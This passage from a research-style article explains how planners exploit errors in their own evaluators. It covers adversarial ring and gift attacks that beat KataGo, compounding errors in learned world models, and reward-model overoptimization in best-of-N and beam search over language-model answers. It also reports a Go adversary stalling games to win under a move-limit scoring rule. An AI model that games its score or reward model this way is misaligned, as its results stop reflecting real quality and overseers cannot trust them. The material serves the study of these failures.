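The result was very different for the fully trained adversary, which had practised against much stronger search. The team took five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. They gave KataGo a billion visits in each position, about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

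The fully trained adversary won with deeper traps than the earlier one. In 25 games that the earlier adversary won, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Selection could explain some of the difference, because shallow traps tend to fail against a strong search, so the second sample would contain fewer of them. But the adversary won about three-quarters of its games at that level, which limits the size of this effect.

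If a search seriously considers three options at every turn, looking two moves further ahead takes nine times as many visits.

The selection formula can make the problem worse, because the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search. Suppose the policy network gives the key move in an attack a probability of 0.1 per cent, the move's average score stays 0.1 below the highest-scoring move's, and α is 1. The search returns to the key move only when its exploration bonus makes up the 0.1 difference, so it gets roughly 0.001 × √N / 0.1 visits. That is 10 visits out of a million and about 316 out of a billion, so with a thousand times more search, the move gets only about 32 times as many visits. If the attack needs a second move that looks just as unpromising, that move would probably get no visits.

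Search corrects an evaluation error when it reaches positions that expose the error. In Go those positions always exist, because a captured ring of stones is removed from the board and the rules determine the final score. But an opponent can set up the capture so that it happens deeper than any practical search reaches.

Tseng and colleagues also discovered a second weakness, the *gift attack*. KataGo gives away two stones when it needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. An adversary using this attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, which is well above the superhuman threshold, but its win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. A moderate search finds the danger because the damage from a gift always appears within a few moves, whereas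 a player setting a ring trap can put almost any number of moves between the mistake and the capture.

### Three defences

Wu responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 KataGo had become almost immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

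Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two of their own. The first was *iterated adversarial training*, in which they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If patch-by-patch processing caused the weakness, the transformer should not have it.

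They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives results for the ring attacks that worked best against deep search. The last column also counts the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
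| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

For the two official KataGo networks, 65,536 visits is about a thousand times what superhuman play requires. The transformer result is weaker evidence, because that program needed roughly 65,536 visits to reach superhuman strength and its adversary was trained with more than four times as much compute as the program itself. It still shows that the convolutional design is not the sole cause of the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never learn how its way of judging groups can fail.

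The defences did help. Two other adversaries trained against the nine-round program won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist known attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing used to train the adversaries. But the training did not give KataGo a general understanding of rings. The new attacks differed mainly in the size and shape of the ring and the bait, and a human who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all.

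The official networks show the same pattern over time. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training data. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack no longer won any games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring adversary further against the May network, with less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train that network. This produced the adversary that won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

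The weakness therefore remained after nearly a year and a half of targeted training. It is less certain whether it remains today, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers had already begun releasing larger and stronger networks by then, and they were still updating the software for the volunteer training run in June 2025. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still lists these attacks among the program's imperfections, but it cites the earlier research and reports no new test.

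### Outside attacks and self-made errors

KataGo's defeats show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make errors that a beginner would avoid. They are a poor guide to how often a planner's own search will lead it into such errors, because a separate adversary found these ones. The adversary played about a million training games against versions of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and it was rewarded for any win. KataGo's own search made it harder to beat, and increasingly so as it searched more.

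When a planner maximises a flawed score, its own search finds the flaw. In the earlier example, where one plan in a thousand was flawed, comparing more plans made the planner more likely to pick a flawed one. So the fall in the adversary's win rate from 100 to 72 per cent is no reason to expect more search to protect such a planner.

Attacking KataGo took a copy of its network and thousands of GPU-days, and retraining KataGo blocked the old attacks until someone developed new ones. A planner, by contrast, always has access to its own evaluator. If the designers correct one error, the next search automatically looks for high scores under the corrected evaluator, including any that come from errors they missed.

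In another way, an outside adversary is a harsher test than ordinary planning. KataGo's adversary learned to delay the capture because shallower traps failed against stronger search. An ordinary planner has no incentive to place bad consequences beyond the depth of its own search, and it chooses a plan with a hidden flaw only if it happens to find one that scores higher than the alternatives. KataGo played tens of millions of games against itself, always looking for positions it rated highly, without encountering enough rings to correct the error. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them, despite years of public use.

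The Go experiments include one likely case of a system exploiting its own score. While Tseng and colleagues were training the gift adversary, it dragged out many games to the 900-move limit, at which point the training software picked a winner from the current board. They worried that it was stalling in positions that counted as wins at the cut-off but would have been losses if the game had continued. When they scored every game that reached the limit as a loss, the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 per cent. When they made the penalty worse than that for any normal defeat, it fell to zero.

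## Planning inside a learned model of the world

KataGo is programmed with the rules of Go, so it predicts the result of every move correctly and can only misjudge how good the resulting position is. A robot has no such rules for friction or balance, so its control program often relies on a world model, which learns the effects of actions from experience. This kind of planner can misjudge both what will happen and how good the outcome would be. Its errors build up over the steps of a plan, and the search tends to pick plans that these errors make look better than they are.

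### How a planner uses a world model

*HaM-World* (2026) describes a typical design, which controls simulated bodies such as a running cheetah and a finger that spins an object. The system turns its current observation into 48 numbers, called the *latent state*, and draws 128 random sequences of six actions. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent state after the first action, uses that prediction as its input for the second action, and continues to the sixth. The score of a sequence is

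r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁵r₅ + γ⁶V,

where each r is the predicted reward at one step, γ is the discount factor and V is a learned estimate of all the reward after the sixth step. The planner keeps the 16 best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this for six rounds. It then carries out only the first action, observes the result and starts again. Each real action therefore follows a comparison of at least 768 imagined futures.

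Only the first prediction in a sequence starts from a real observation. Each later one starts from the previous prediction, including its error. In the finger task, the squared error of the predicted state was 0.72 after three steps, 2.53 after seven and 11.55 after 20. Even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step gets every step right in only 82 per cent of 20-step sequences and 37 per cent of 100-step sequences.

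This growth makes long predictions unreliable, and the search then favours the predictions that are too optimistic. Suppose an action leads to the best state one time in five, and the training data contain two attempts at it. There is a 4 per cent chance that both attempts succeed, in which case a model that only counts outcomes treats success as certain. With 20 such actions, the chance that the model makes this mistake at least once is 56 per cent. If it does, a planner looking for the surest route to the best state will choose an action that the model got wrong.

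Neural world models have the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that an optimised plan need not resemble the behaviour in the training data. The plan often leads to states that were rare or absent in that data, where the model's predictions are poor. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats such plans as adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a network err, and measures how often standard planners produce them. Researchers call a planner's use of the model's errors *model exploitation*.

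### Shorter horizons for poorer models

One remedy is to shorten the planning horizon, so that the planner considers fewer future consequences. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can give better plans when the model is learned from little data, even if the designers care about the long run. Petrik and Scherrer had found a similar benefit in 2009 for planners that rely on approximations.

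Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. They built each model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. They then computed the best *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, under various discount factors (γ), and judged every policy with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. As the γ used for planning rose from zero, losses typically fell and then rose again. The best γ for planning increased with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps.

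Such short planning horizons would fail in many real tasks. In these random problems, each action can lead to any of half the states, so its effects fade quickly and a short-sighted planner misses little. In a task where the reward comes only at the end, the same planner would not look far enough ahead to take it into account.

The explanation is a form of overfitting. When the discount factor γ is 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ rises and the planner looks further ahead, more policies could be the best one under some set of predictions, so errors in the model can change the plan in more ways. With ten states and two actions, the number of such policies eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible.

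Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss. If h is the planner's effective horizon, h* is the true one and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the loss is at most

(h* − h) + 2h² × s,

where s measures sampling error and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The first term is the cost of ignoring late rewards, and the second is the cost of relying on an inaccurate model. The formula explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is too loose for choosing one. With 25 observations per action and a true horizon of 100, it allows a loss of more than 99 out of a possible 100. A more practical method is to hold back some of the data and test different values of γ on it, which came close to the best fixed value at every data size they tried.

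The same pattern appeared in a problem called RockSample, where the planner had a correct simulator but could try only a limited number of simulated futures. Its errors came from sampling too few futures. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the main result and found that it also works to have the planner assume that some of its actions will be replaced by random ones. Under this assumption, a plan that succeeds only if every step goes exactly as predicted scores lower. A moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew. The benefit therefore comes from keeping the plan from fitting the model's errors too closely, and a short horizon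 is only one way to do that.

### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

A planner needs its model to rank policies correctly, which is a different requirement from predicting their values accurately. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on this. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in reality, and Ĵ(π) the reward that the world model predicts for it. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

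J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A planner that chose between these two policies by their predicted rewards would take the worse one. A model is exploitable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, however accurate it is otherwise. Halving the value of every policy does not make a model exploitable, because the order stays the same.

The main theorem is that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough, meaning that it contains some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where all policies have the same value in reality or in the model. A model that rates some unequal policies as equal must therefore reverse the order of some other pair, unless it rates all policies as equal.

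The proof considers small changes to a policy. At any policy, the true value and the predicted value each have a direction in which they rise fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions are the same everywhere, the two rankings are identical. Restricting the planner to good policies does not help, because the same argument applies to the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best.

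This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies in a reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and the planner may never come close to choosing either. The theorem also does not cover planners that choose from a finite list of policies. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking by the same kind of reversal, with a wrong reward function in place of a wrong model. They showed that imperfect but safe reward functions exist for nearly any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee does not extend to world models, but its counterexample is harmless because every possible model in that task ranks the three listed policies correctly.

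### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper counts a reversal only if π is better than π′ by more than a margin ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the model. It then proves that no such reversal can occur, whatever the set of policies, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than

H(ε,δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

Three quantities enter this formula:

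- H is the *safe horizon*, in steps.
- ε is the largest reversal that the designers will tolerate, in units of reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ε = 1 is the most that one step can pay.
- δ is the model's largest error in predicting a single step. For each action in each state, it compares the true probabilities of the next states with the predicted ones, adds up the differences and halves the total. The highest result for any action in any state is δ. An error of 0.01 means that the model never puts more than 1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place.

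With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The last column below gives the largest possible reversal if the designers used a horizon of 101 steps anyway. The best possible total reward over that horizon is 101.

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest possible reversal at 101 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 91.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 9.2 |
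| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1 |

Planning 101 steps ahead instead of 11, about nine times as far, requires a model that is a hundred times more accurate. If the model estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, its error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this gain requires about ten thousand times as much data. The required accuracy rises this quickly because a longer horizon gives the predictions more chances to go wrong and lets each mistake affect more of the later rewards.

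The paper proves that the limit is exact with an example that works like a machine with two buttons. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. Button A is harmless and button B breaks the machine 1 per cent of the time, but the model has them the wrong way round, so each of its predictions is off by only one percentage point. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, always pressing A is worth 11 and always pressing B is worth 10. The model swaps these values, so the planner chooses B. With an effective horizon of 101 steps, the values are 101 and 50.5, and this choice loses half of the reward.

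This is a worst-case guarantee, so reversals larger than ε are possible beyond H but not certain. If the model instead overstated the risk of both buttons by one percentage point, it would rank them correctly at every horizon. The formula gives the same result for both models because it uses only the size of the largest error.

The policy the planner chooses can also be worse than the best one by more than ε if the model rates the two almost equally. Within the safe horizon, the proof implies that this gap is at most 2ε, because the predicted value of each policy is off by at most ε.

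The formula is hard to apply to a real system because nobody can check a robot's model in every state. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. If a model predicts with certainty that a robot arm will stop one millimetre from where it actually stops, it puts all the probability on the wrong state. δ is then 1 and the safe horizon is only two steps, even though the error may be harmless. Varying the horizon is one way to avoid relying on the worst error in any state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a system that learns how much error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable, which made it learn more efficiently.

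### Experiments with deeper search and better models

*HaM-World* tested how far ahead its planner should predict. It varied only the search depth of trained systems and left their networks unchanged. The discount factor stayed at 0.99, so the planner counted distant rewards at every depth. The search depth set the point at which the planner stopped predicting step by step and relied on the estimate V.

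| Task | Score at the usual 6 steps | Best depth | Score at best depth | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead produced worse results than planning six steps ahead on three of the four tasks, and took more than three times as long. The researchers attribute the losses to accumulated prediction errors, which are probably part of the explanation. But the planner drew the same number of candidates at both depths, even though a 20-step sequence has more than three times as many actions to get right, so a less thorough search could also have lowered the scores. The networks had also trained on eight-step sequences, so planning 20 steps ahead required predictions well beyond the length they were trained on.

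Better predictions did help this planner over short distances. In each of 600 test situations, it and a rival system, TD-MPC2, ranked the same 64 action sequences. The planner, which had smaller errors in predicted reward, put the sequence that was actually best first 33 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for TD-MPC2. Random ranking would do so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Over longer distances, a model's prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it plans. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel, a world model that works from images, and tested it in an arena where a dot must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared two of his own versions with the original researchers' release. In the table, an error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing moves. Each percentage comes from 50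 attempts, and the distance to the goal is the number of video frames between the start and the goal in a recorded run.

| One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate models did better on near goals and much worse on far ones. They overshot the far goals and, with 50 steps allowed, finished further from them on average than a dot moving at random. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may push the planner towards extreme actions, but did not test this. The more accurate models also took in three frames at a time, while the less accurate one took in only one, which could explain the difference instead. Singh trained each version only once.

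The experiment moved the goals further away but kept every plan at 25 actions, so its results are mainly evidence about long tasks rather than long plans. Still, choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would have meant choosing one that failed on most of the distant goals.

### Replanning after each observation

The planner in *HaM-World* carries out only the first action of each plan before replanning, which keeps errors from accumulating in the real world. Suppose a robot drifts one centimetre to the side at each step and its model does not predict the drift. After 25 steps without observing its position, the robot is 25 centimetres off course, but if it observes and replans after every step, it can correct each centimetre before the next one is added. Replanning is also why a planner can work well with a model that ranks the best action sequence first only a third of the time.

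The planner in Singh's experiment carried out all 25 actions in a plan before planning again, so a 50-step attempt contained only two plans. Replanning more often might have reduced the overshooting, though results with the two accurate models barely improved when Singh allowed 150 steps, enough for six plans. This suggests that each new plan repeated much the same mistake.

Replanning corrects the planner's information about the current state but does not correct its model. The HaM-World planner replanned after every action at all search depths, yet looking 20 steps ahead still lowered its score on the finger task by 86 per cent. Predictions about the twentieth step can still determine which first action looks best. On the machine with two buttons, replanning makes no difference, because the planner presses the wrong button at every step and observes that the machine is still running until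 it breaks permanently.

Fixing that kind of mistake means changing the model or checking the plan. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* proposes retraining the model on the planner's own trajectories, so that it learns about the states that planning leads to. Some errors may remain, as with KataGo's training on ring positions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* proposes a check that goes from the planned actions to the predicted states and back, because the world models it examined could not detect bad plans on their own.

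## Language models picking the best of many candidate answers

A language model generates text partly at random, so asking it the same question twice usually produces two different answers. Developers can therefore generate many answers, score them and return the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a learned network that makes mistakes. Generating more answers usually improves the result up to a point, after which accuracy can fall, sometimes below that of a single answer. Some of the researchers who analysed this problem in language models had already encountered it in video games, where they could rule out every source of error except the scorer.

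### Atari games: exact rules, unreliable values

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took programs trained to play Atari games at a superhuman level and let them search before each move. Each program had a value network that estimated the future reward of every action. Without search, the program took the action with the highest estimate. With search, it tried every sequence of up to four actions in a copy of the game, added the rewards along the way to the estimated value at the end, and took the first action of the best sequence. Unlike a learned world model, the copy predicted every outcome correctly because it ran the real game software.

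Search still lowered the score in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and searching only one step ahead lowered it most. In one Breakout position, the ball was dropping and the correct move was left, which the program chose without search. With one-step search, it moved right instead, because the network gave the position after moving left the lowest value of the four possible next positions. That low value was accurate, since the program was about to lose, but the network overrated the other three positions because they had rarely appeared in its training.

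During training, each program had mostly taken the actions it rated highest, so it had little data on what happens after other actions. Hallak and colleagues measured the gap between the value of an action and the value recalculated one step later. This gap was larger for the other actions than for the highest-rated one, by a factor of 1.5 in Breakout and 2 in Frostbite.

A search that picks the highest estimate favours actions with noisier estimates. Suppose that all actions are equally good and that the estimates for unfamiliar ones have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of three such estimates is 1.7 too high on average, and the highest of 17 is 3.6 too high. The familiar action has only one estimate, so picking the highest doesn't inflate it. This fits the results for Frostbite, which has 18 actions and is where search did the most harm. One-step search agreed with the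 program's original choice in only 2 per cent of Frostbite positions and 18 per cent of Breakout positions. Random choices would have agreed in about 6 and 25 per cent, so the search tended to avoid the actions most familiar to the network.

The correction subtracts the expected size of this bonus from every unfamiliar action. For a game with A actions and a search of depth d, the penalty is about

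γ^d × [√(2 log A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d−1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2],

where γ is the discount factor, σₒ is the noise in values that follow the preferred action and σₑ the noise in values that follow any other. The program estimates both from the gaps described above. With the penalty, scores rose steadily with depth. Four-step search often more than doubled the original score, and in BeamRider it multiplied the score by about five. In Asteroids, ordinary search worked just as well. The researchers also tuned the strength of the penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

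Programs that searched throughout their training needed no correction, because their networks learned the values of the positions that search reaches. After two days of training, a program that looked four steps ahead scored 17,929 in Asteroids, compared with 2,093 for one that looked one step ahead.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

Dalal and colleagues applied a similar analysis to *beam search*, which keeps only the best few partial answers at each reasoning step. At width k, the search keeps the best k of k² candidates. At width 1 there is only one candidate, so the model writes one answer without any selection.

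The theory assumes a pool of n candidates with only one right answer, which is better than the others by Δ. Each candidate's score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The optimizer's curse inflates the score of the highest-scoring wrong candidate but not that of the right one.

To estimate by how much, let t be the height, in units of σ, that about one of the n − 1 errors will exceed. The chance that a normal error exceeds t shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). Setting (n − 1) × e^(−t²/2) equal to 1 gives t = √(2 log(n − 1)), so the best wrong candidate receives a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This bonus cancels the right candidate's advantage Δ when the pool reaches

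n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

Dalal and colleagues call n̂ the maximum useful number of candidates. It grows very quickly as the scorer becomes more accurate, so they advise developers to improve the scorer before widening the search. The last two columns below, calculated from the same assumptions, give the chance of choosing the right candidate from a pool of n̂ candidates.

| Δ/σ | Limit n̂ | Highest score is right | Random pick is right |
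|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 63% (3 candidates) | 33% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 71% (8 candidates) | 13% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% (91 candidates) | 1% |

The researchers tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored candidates with either *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a text is to the language model that wrote it, or a network trained to judge whether the latest reasoning step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

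| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Selecting by perplexity lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points, while selecting with the trained scorer raised Mistral's by 8.9 points. The researchers conclude that n̂ is about 2 for perplexity and at least 16 for the trained scorer. But they did not measure Δ or σ, so the results are consistent with the formula but do not test it.

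### Why equal noise cannot explain the losses

The formula does not explain why a wider search would do worse than a single answer. If all the candidates were equally good and their errors were independent and equally spread, each would be equally likely to score highest. Adding Δ to the right candidate's score can only raise its chance of scoring highest. The top-scored candidate is therefore right at least as often as one picked at random, however large the pool. With Δ = 3σ and 1,000 candidates, far more than n̂, the right candidate still scores highest 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a random pick.

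An answer picked at random from the pool is as likely to be right as a single answer. The chance of success falls in this model only because every added candidate is assumed to be wrong. When a real language model writes more answers, some of the new ones are usually right. Dalal and colleagues note that n̂ is a cautious estimate and that search may keep helping beyond it. That caveat fits the mathematics better than their conclusion that widening the search further does harm.

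If the losses with perplexity are real, the model's assumptions imply that the scorer's errors favoured wrong answers. The experiment did not measure those errors directly, but this explanation is plausible because a smooth but mistaken step can be more predictable than a careful correct one. Chance may also explain part of the losses, since Llama's score at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points.

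The paper's analysis of individual questions is inconclusive. In 25 cases where a single answer was right and the wider search was wrong, the wider search consistently chose an answer with a better perplexity score. But the best of many scores will usually be better than a single score, whichever answer is right. In 44 per cent of 2,770 selections on biology questions, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, which the researchers describe as close to random selection. Random selection would explain why search failed to help, but it would not make the answers worse.

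### Best-of-N selection

*Best-of-N* is a simpler method in which the language model writes N complete answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues' experiments on scaling laws made its main weakness widely known. As N grew, true quality rose to a peak and then fell, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Researchers call this *reward-model overoptimization*, a form of reward hacking.

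Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how much true reward the method can lose compared with a good way of answering. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the language model's ordinary answers, measured as a root mean square, and C reflects how rarely the language model produces good answers. If one answer in a hundred is good, C is about 100. The C term is the loss from generating too few answers to include a good one, so it shrinks as N grows.

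The ε√N term accounts for the loss from picking an overrated answer. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N samples, so selection makes any answer at most N times as likely as in a single attempt. Selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by at most N, and the typical error by at most √N. For example, a reward model with a typical error of 0.05 could have a typical error as high as 0.5 on answers selected from 100 samples.

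This worst case can occur when the errors are concentrated in a few answers. If the reward model overrates 1 per cent of answers by 0.5 and scores the rest perfectly, its typical error is still 0.05, but a pool of 100 answers has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one overrated answer. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of the order given by the formula can occur, but they do not show that every reward model has such errors.

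### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-N, N determines both how many good answers the pool is likely to contain and how strongly selection favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with *pessimistic selection*. Their method uses the pool to set a threshold, then accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A fixed setting limits how much selection can raise any answer's probability, so beyond a certain point, generating more answers no longer makes selection favour high scores more strongly.

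They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 answers per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
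| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N made results worse only with the weakest reward model, and even with that model it improved results on a harder mathematics set. With the two strongest reward models, pessimism had no advantage. The comparison also slightly favours pessimism, because the researchers used its best setting for each case but did not choose the best N for best-of-N.

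Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. When the network predicts badly on a new answer, that answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error from the answer's score. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at 512.

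| Test | OASST reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training problems had supplied the ordinary answers. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, because the reward model was so misleading that using even a corrected version of its score led to worse choices.

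In one example, the reward model ranked a long, methodical answer first among 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry, even though it was wrong and did not follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty may therefore work partly by filtering out badly formatted answers, which is easier than detecting faulty reasoning. It could also reject an excellent answer because it is unusual.

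### Which answers get the extreme scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the rise and fall by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. Average scores matter most when the pool is small, but the winner of a large pool has an extremely high score, so the outcome depends on which group produces more such scores.

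Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and correct answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones. In the middle column below, the scores of both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. In the right-hand column, the standard deviation for correct answers is only 1.

| Answers generated | Chance of a right answer, equal spread | Chance of a right answer, wrong scores more spread out |
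|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 71% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 9% |

With equal spread, accuracy approaches 100 per cent, which supports the objection to Dalal and colleagues' limit. In the right-hand column, the reward model is more consistent about right answers, yet a large search almost always returns a wrong one. The best right answer scores about μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) and the best wrong one about μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. These are equal at

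n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

For the right-hand column n* is about 7, and accuracy actually peaks at 73 per cent with five answers.

Yano and colleagues then tested real reward models on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. With one eight-billion-parameter reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5 per cent with 32 answers to 39.5 per cent with 8,192. On the problems where they found reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16.2 per cent with 256 answers to 4.9 per cent with 8,192. The overall average did not show this fall, though a fall is unsurprising in a group defined by reward hacking.

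They also found that in 71 per cent of cases, right answers had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers had a larger spread. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually collapse in all of these cases. Overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers, so either the collapse comes later or a normal distribution fits the highest scores poorly. The second explanation is likely for at least some of the data, because on GSM8K all six reward models gave a minority of wrong answers unusually low scores. Those low scores increase the spread, but answers that receive them are never selected.

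Their remedy is to estimate n* from the scores as they come in and stop generating answers once the pool reaches it. With the same reward model and a limit of 8,192 answers, this raised accuracy on the reward-hacking problems from 4.9 to 8.6 per cent and used 28 per cent fewer answers, but overall accuracy barely changed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Thomas and Kwa showed that errors independent of true quality can also cancel the gain from search if their tails are heavy enough, meaning that very large errors occur often enough. By contrast, suppose that quality and error both follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and that a search finds an answer with a score of 6. A quality and an error of at least 3 each occur together about twice in a million answers, while an error of 6 or more occurs about once in a billion. The high score is therefore much more likely to include some real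 quality than to come from error alone.

Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 6 then occurs once in 216 answers, about 90 times as often as a quality above 3 and an error above 3 occur together. Most answers with very high scores are then ordinary answers with huge errors, so a very large search picks an answer little better than a random one.

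Heavy-tailed scores do not necessarily cause this problem. Yano and colleagues show that more search keeps helping if the scores of right answers have a heavier upper tail than those of wrong answers. In that case, even an extremely high score from the reward model is good evidence that the answer is right.

### When more candidates keep helping

Careful checking can keep a large search useful. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, write 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a formal argument and looked for mistakes. An answer's score was the share of its checks in which the model judged it correct. If the highest-scoring answers were nearly tied but conflicted, the model compared them in pairs.

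| Test | One answer | Most common of 200 answers | Best-checked of 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
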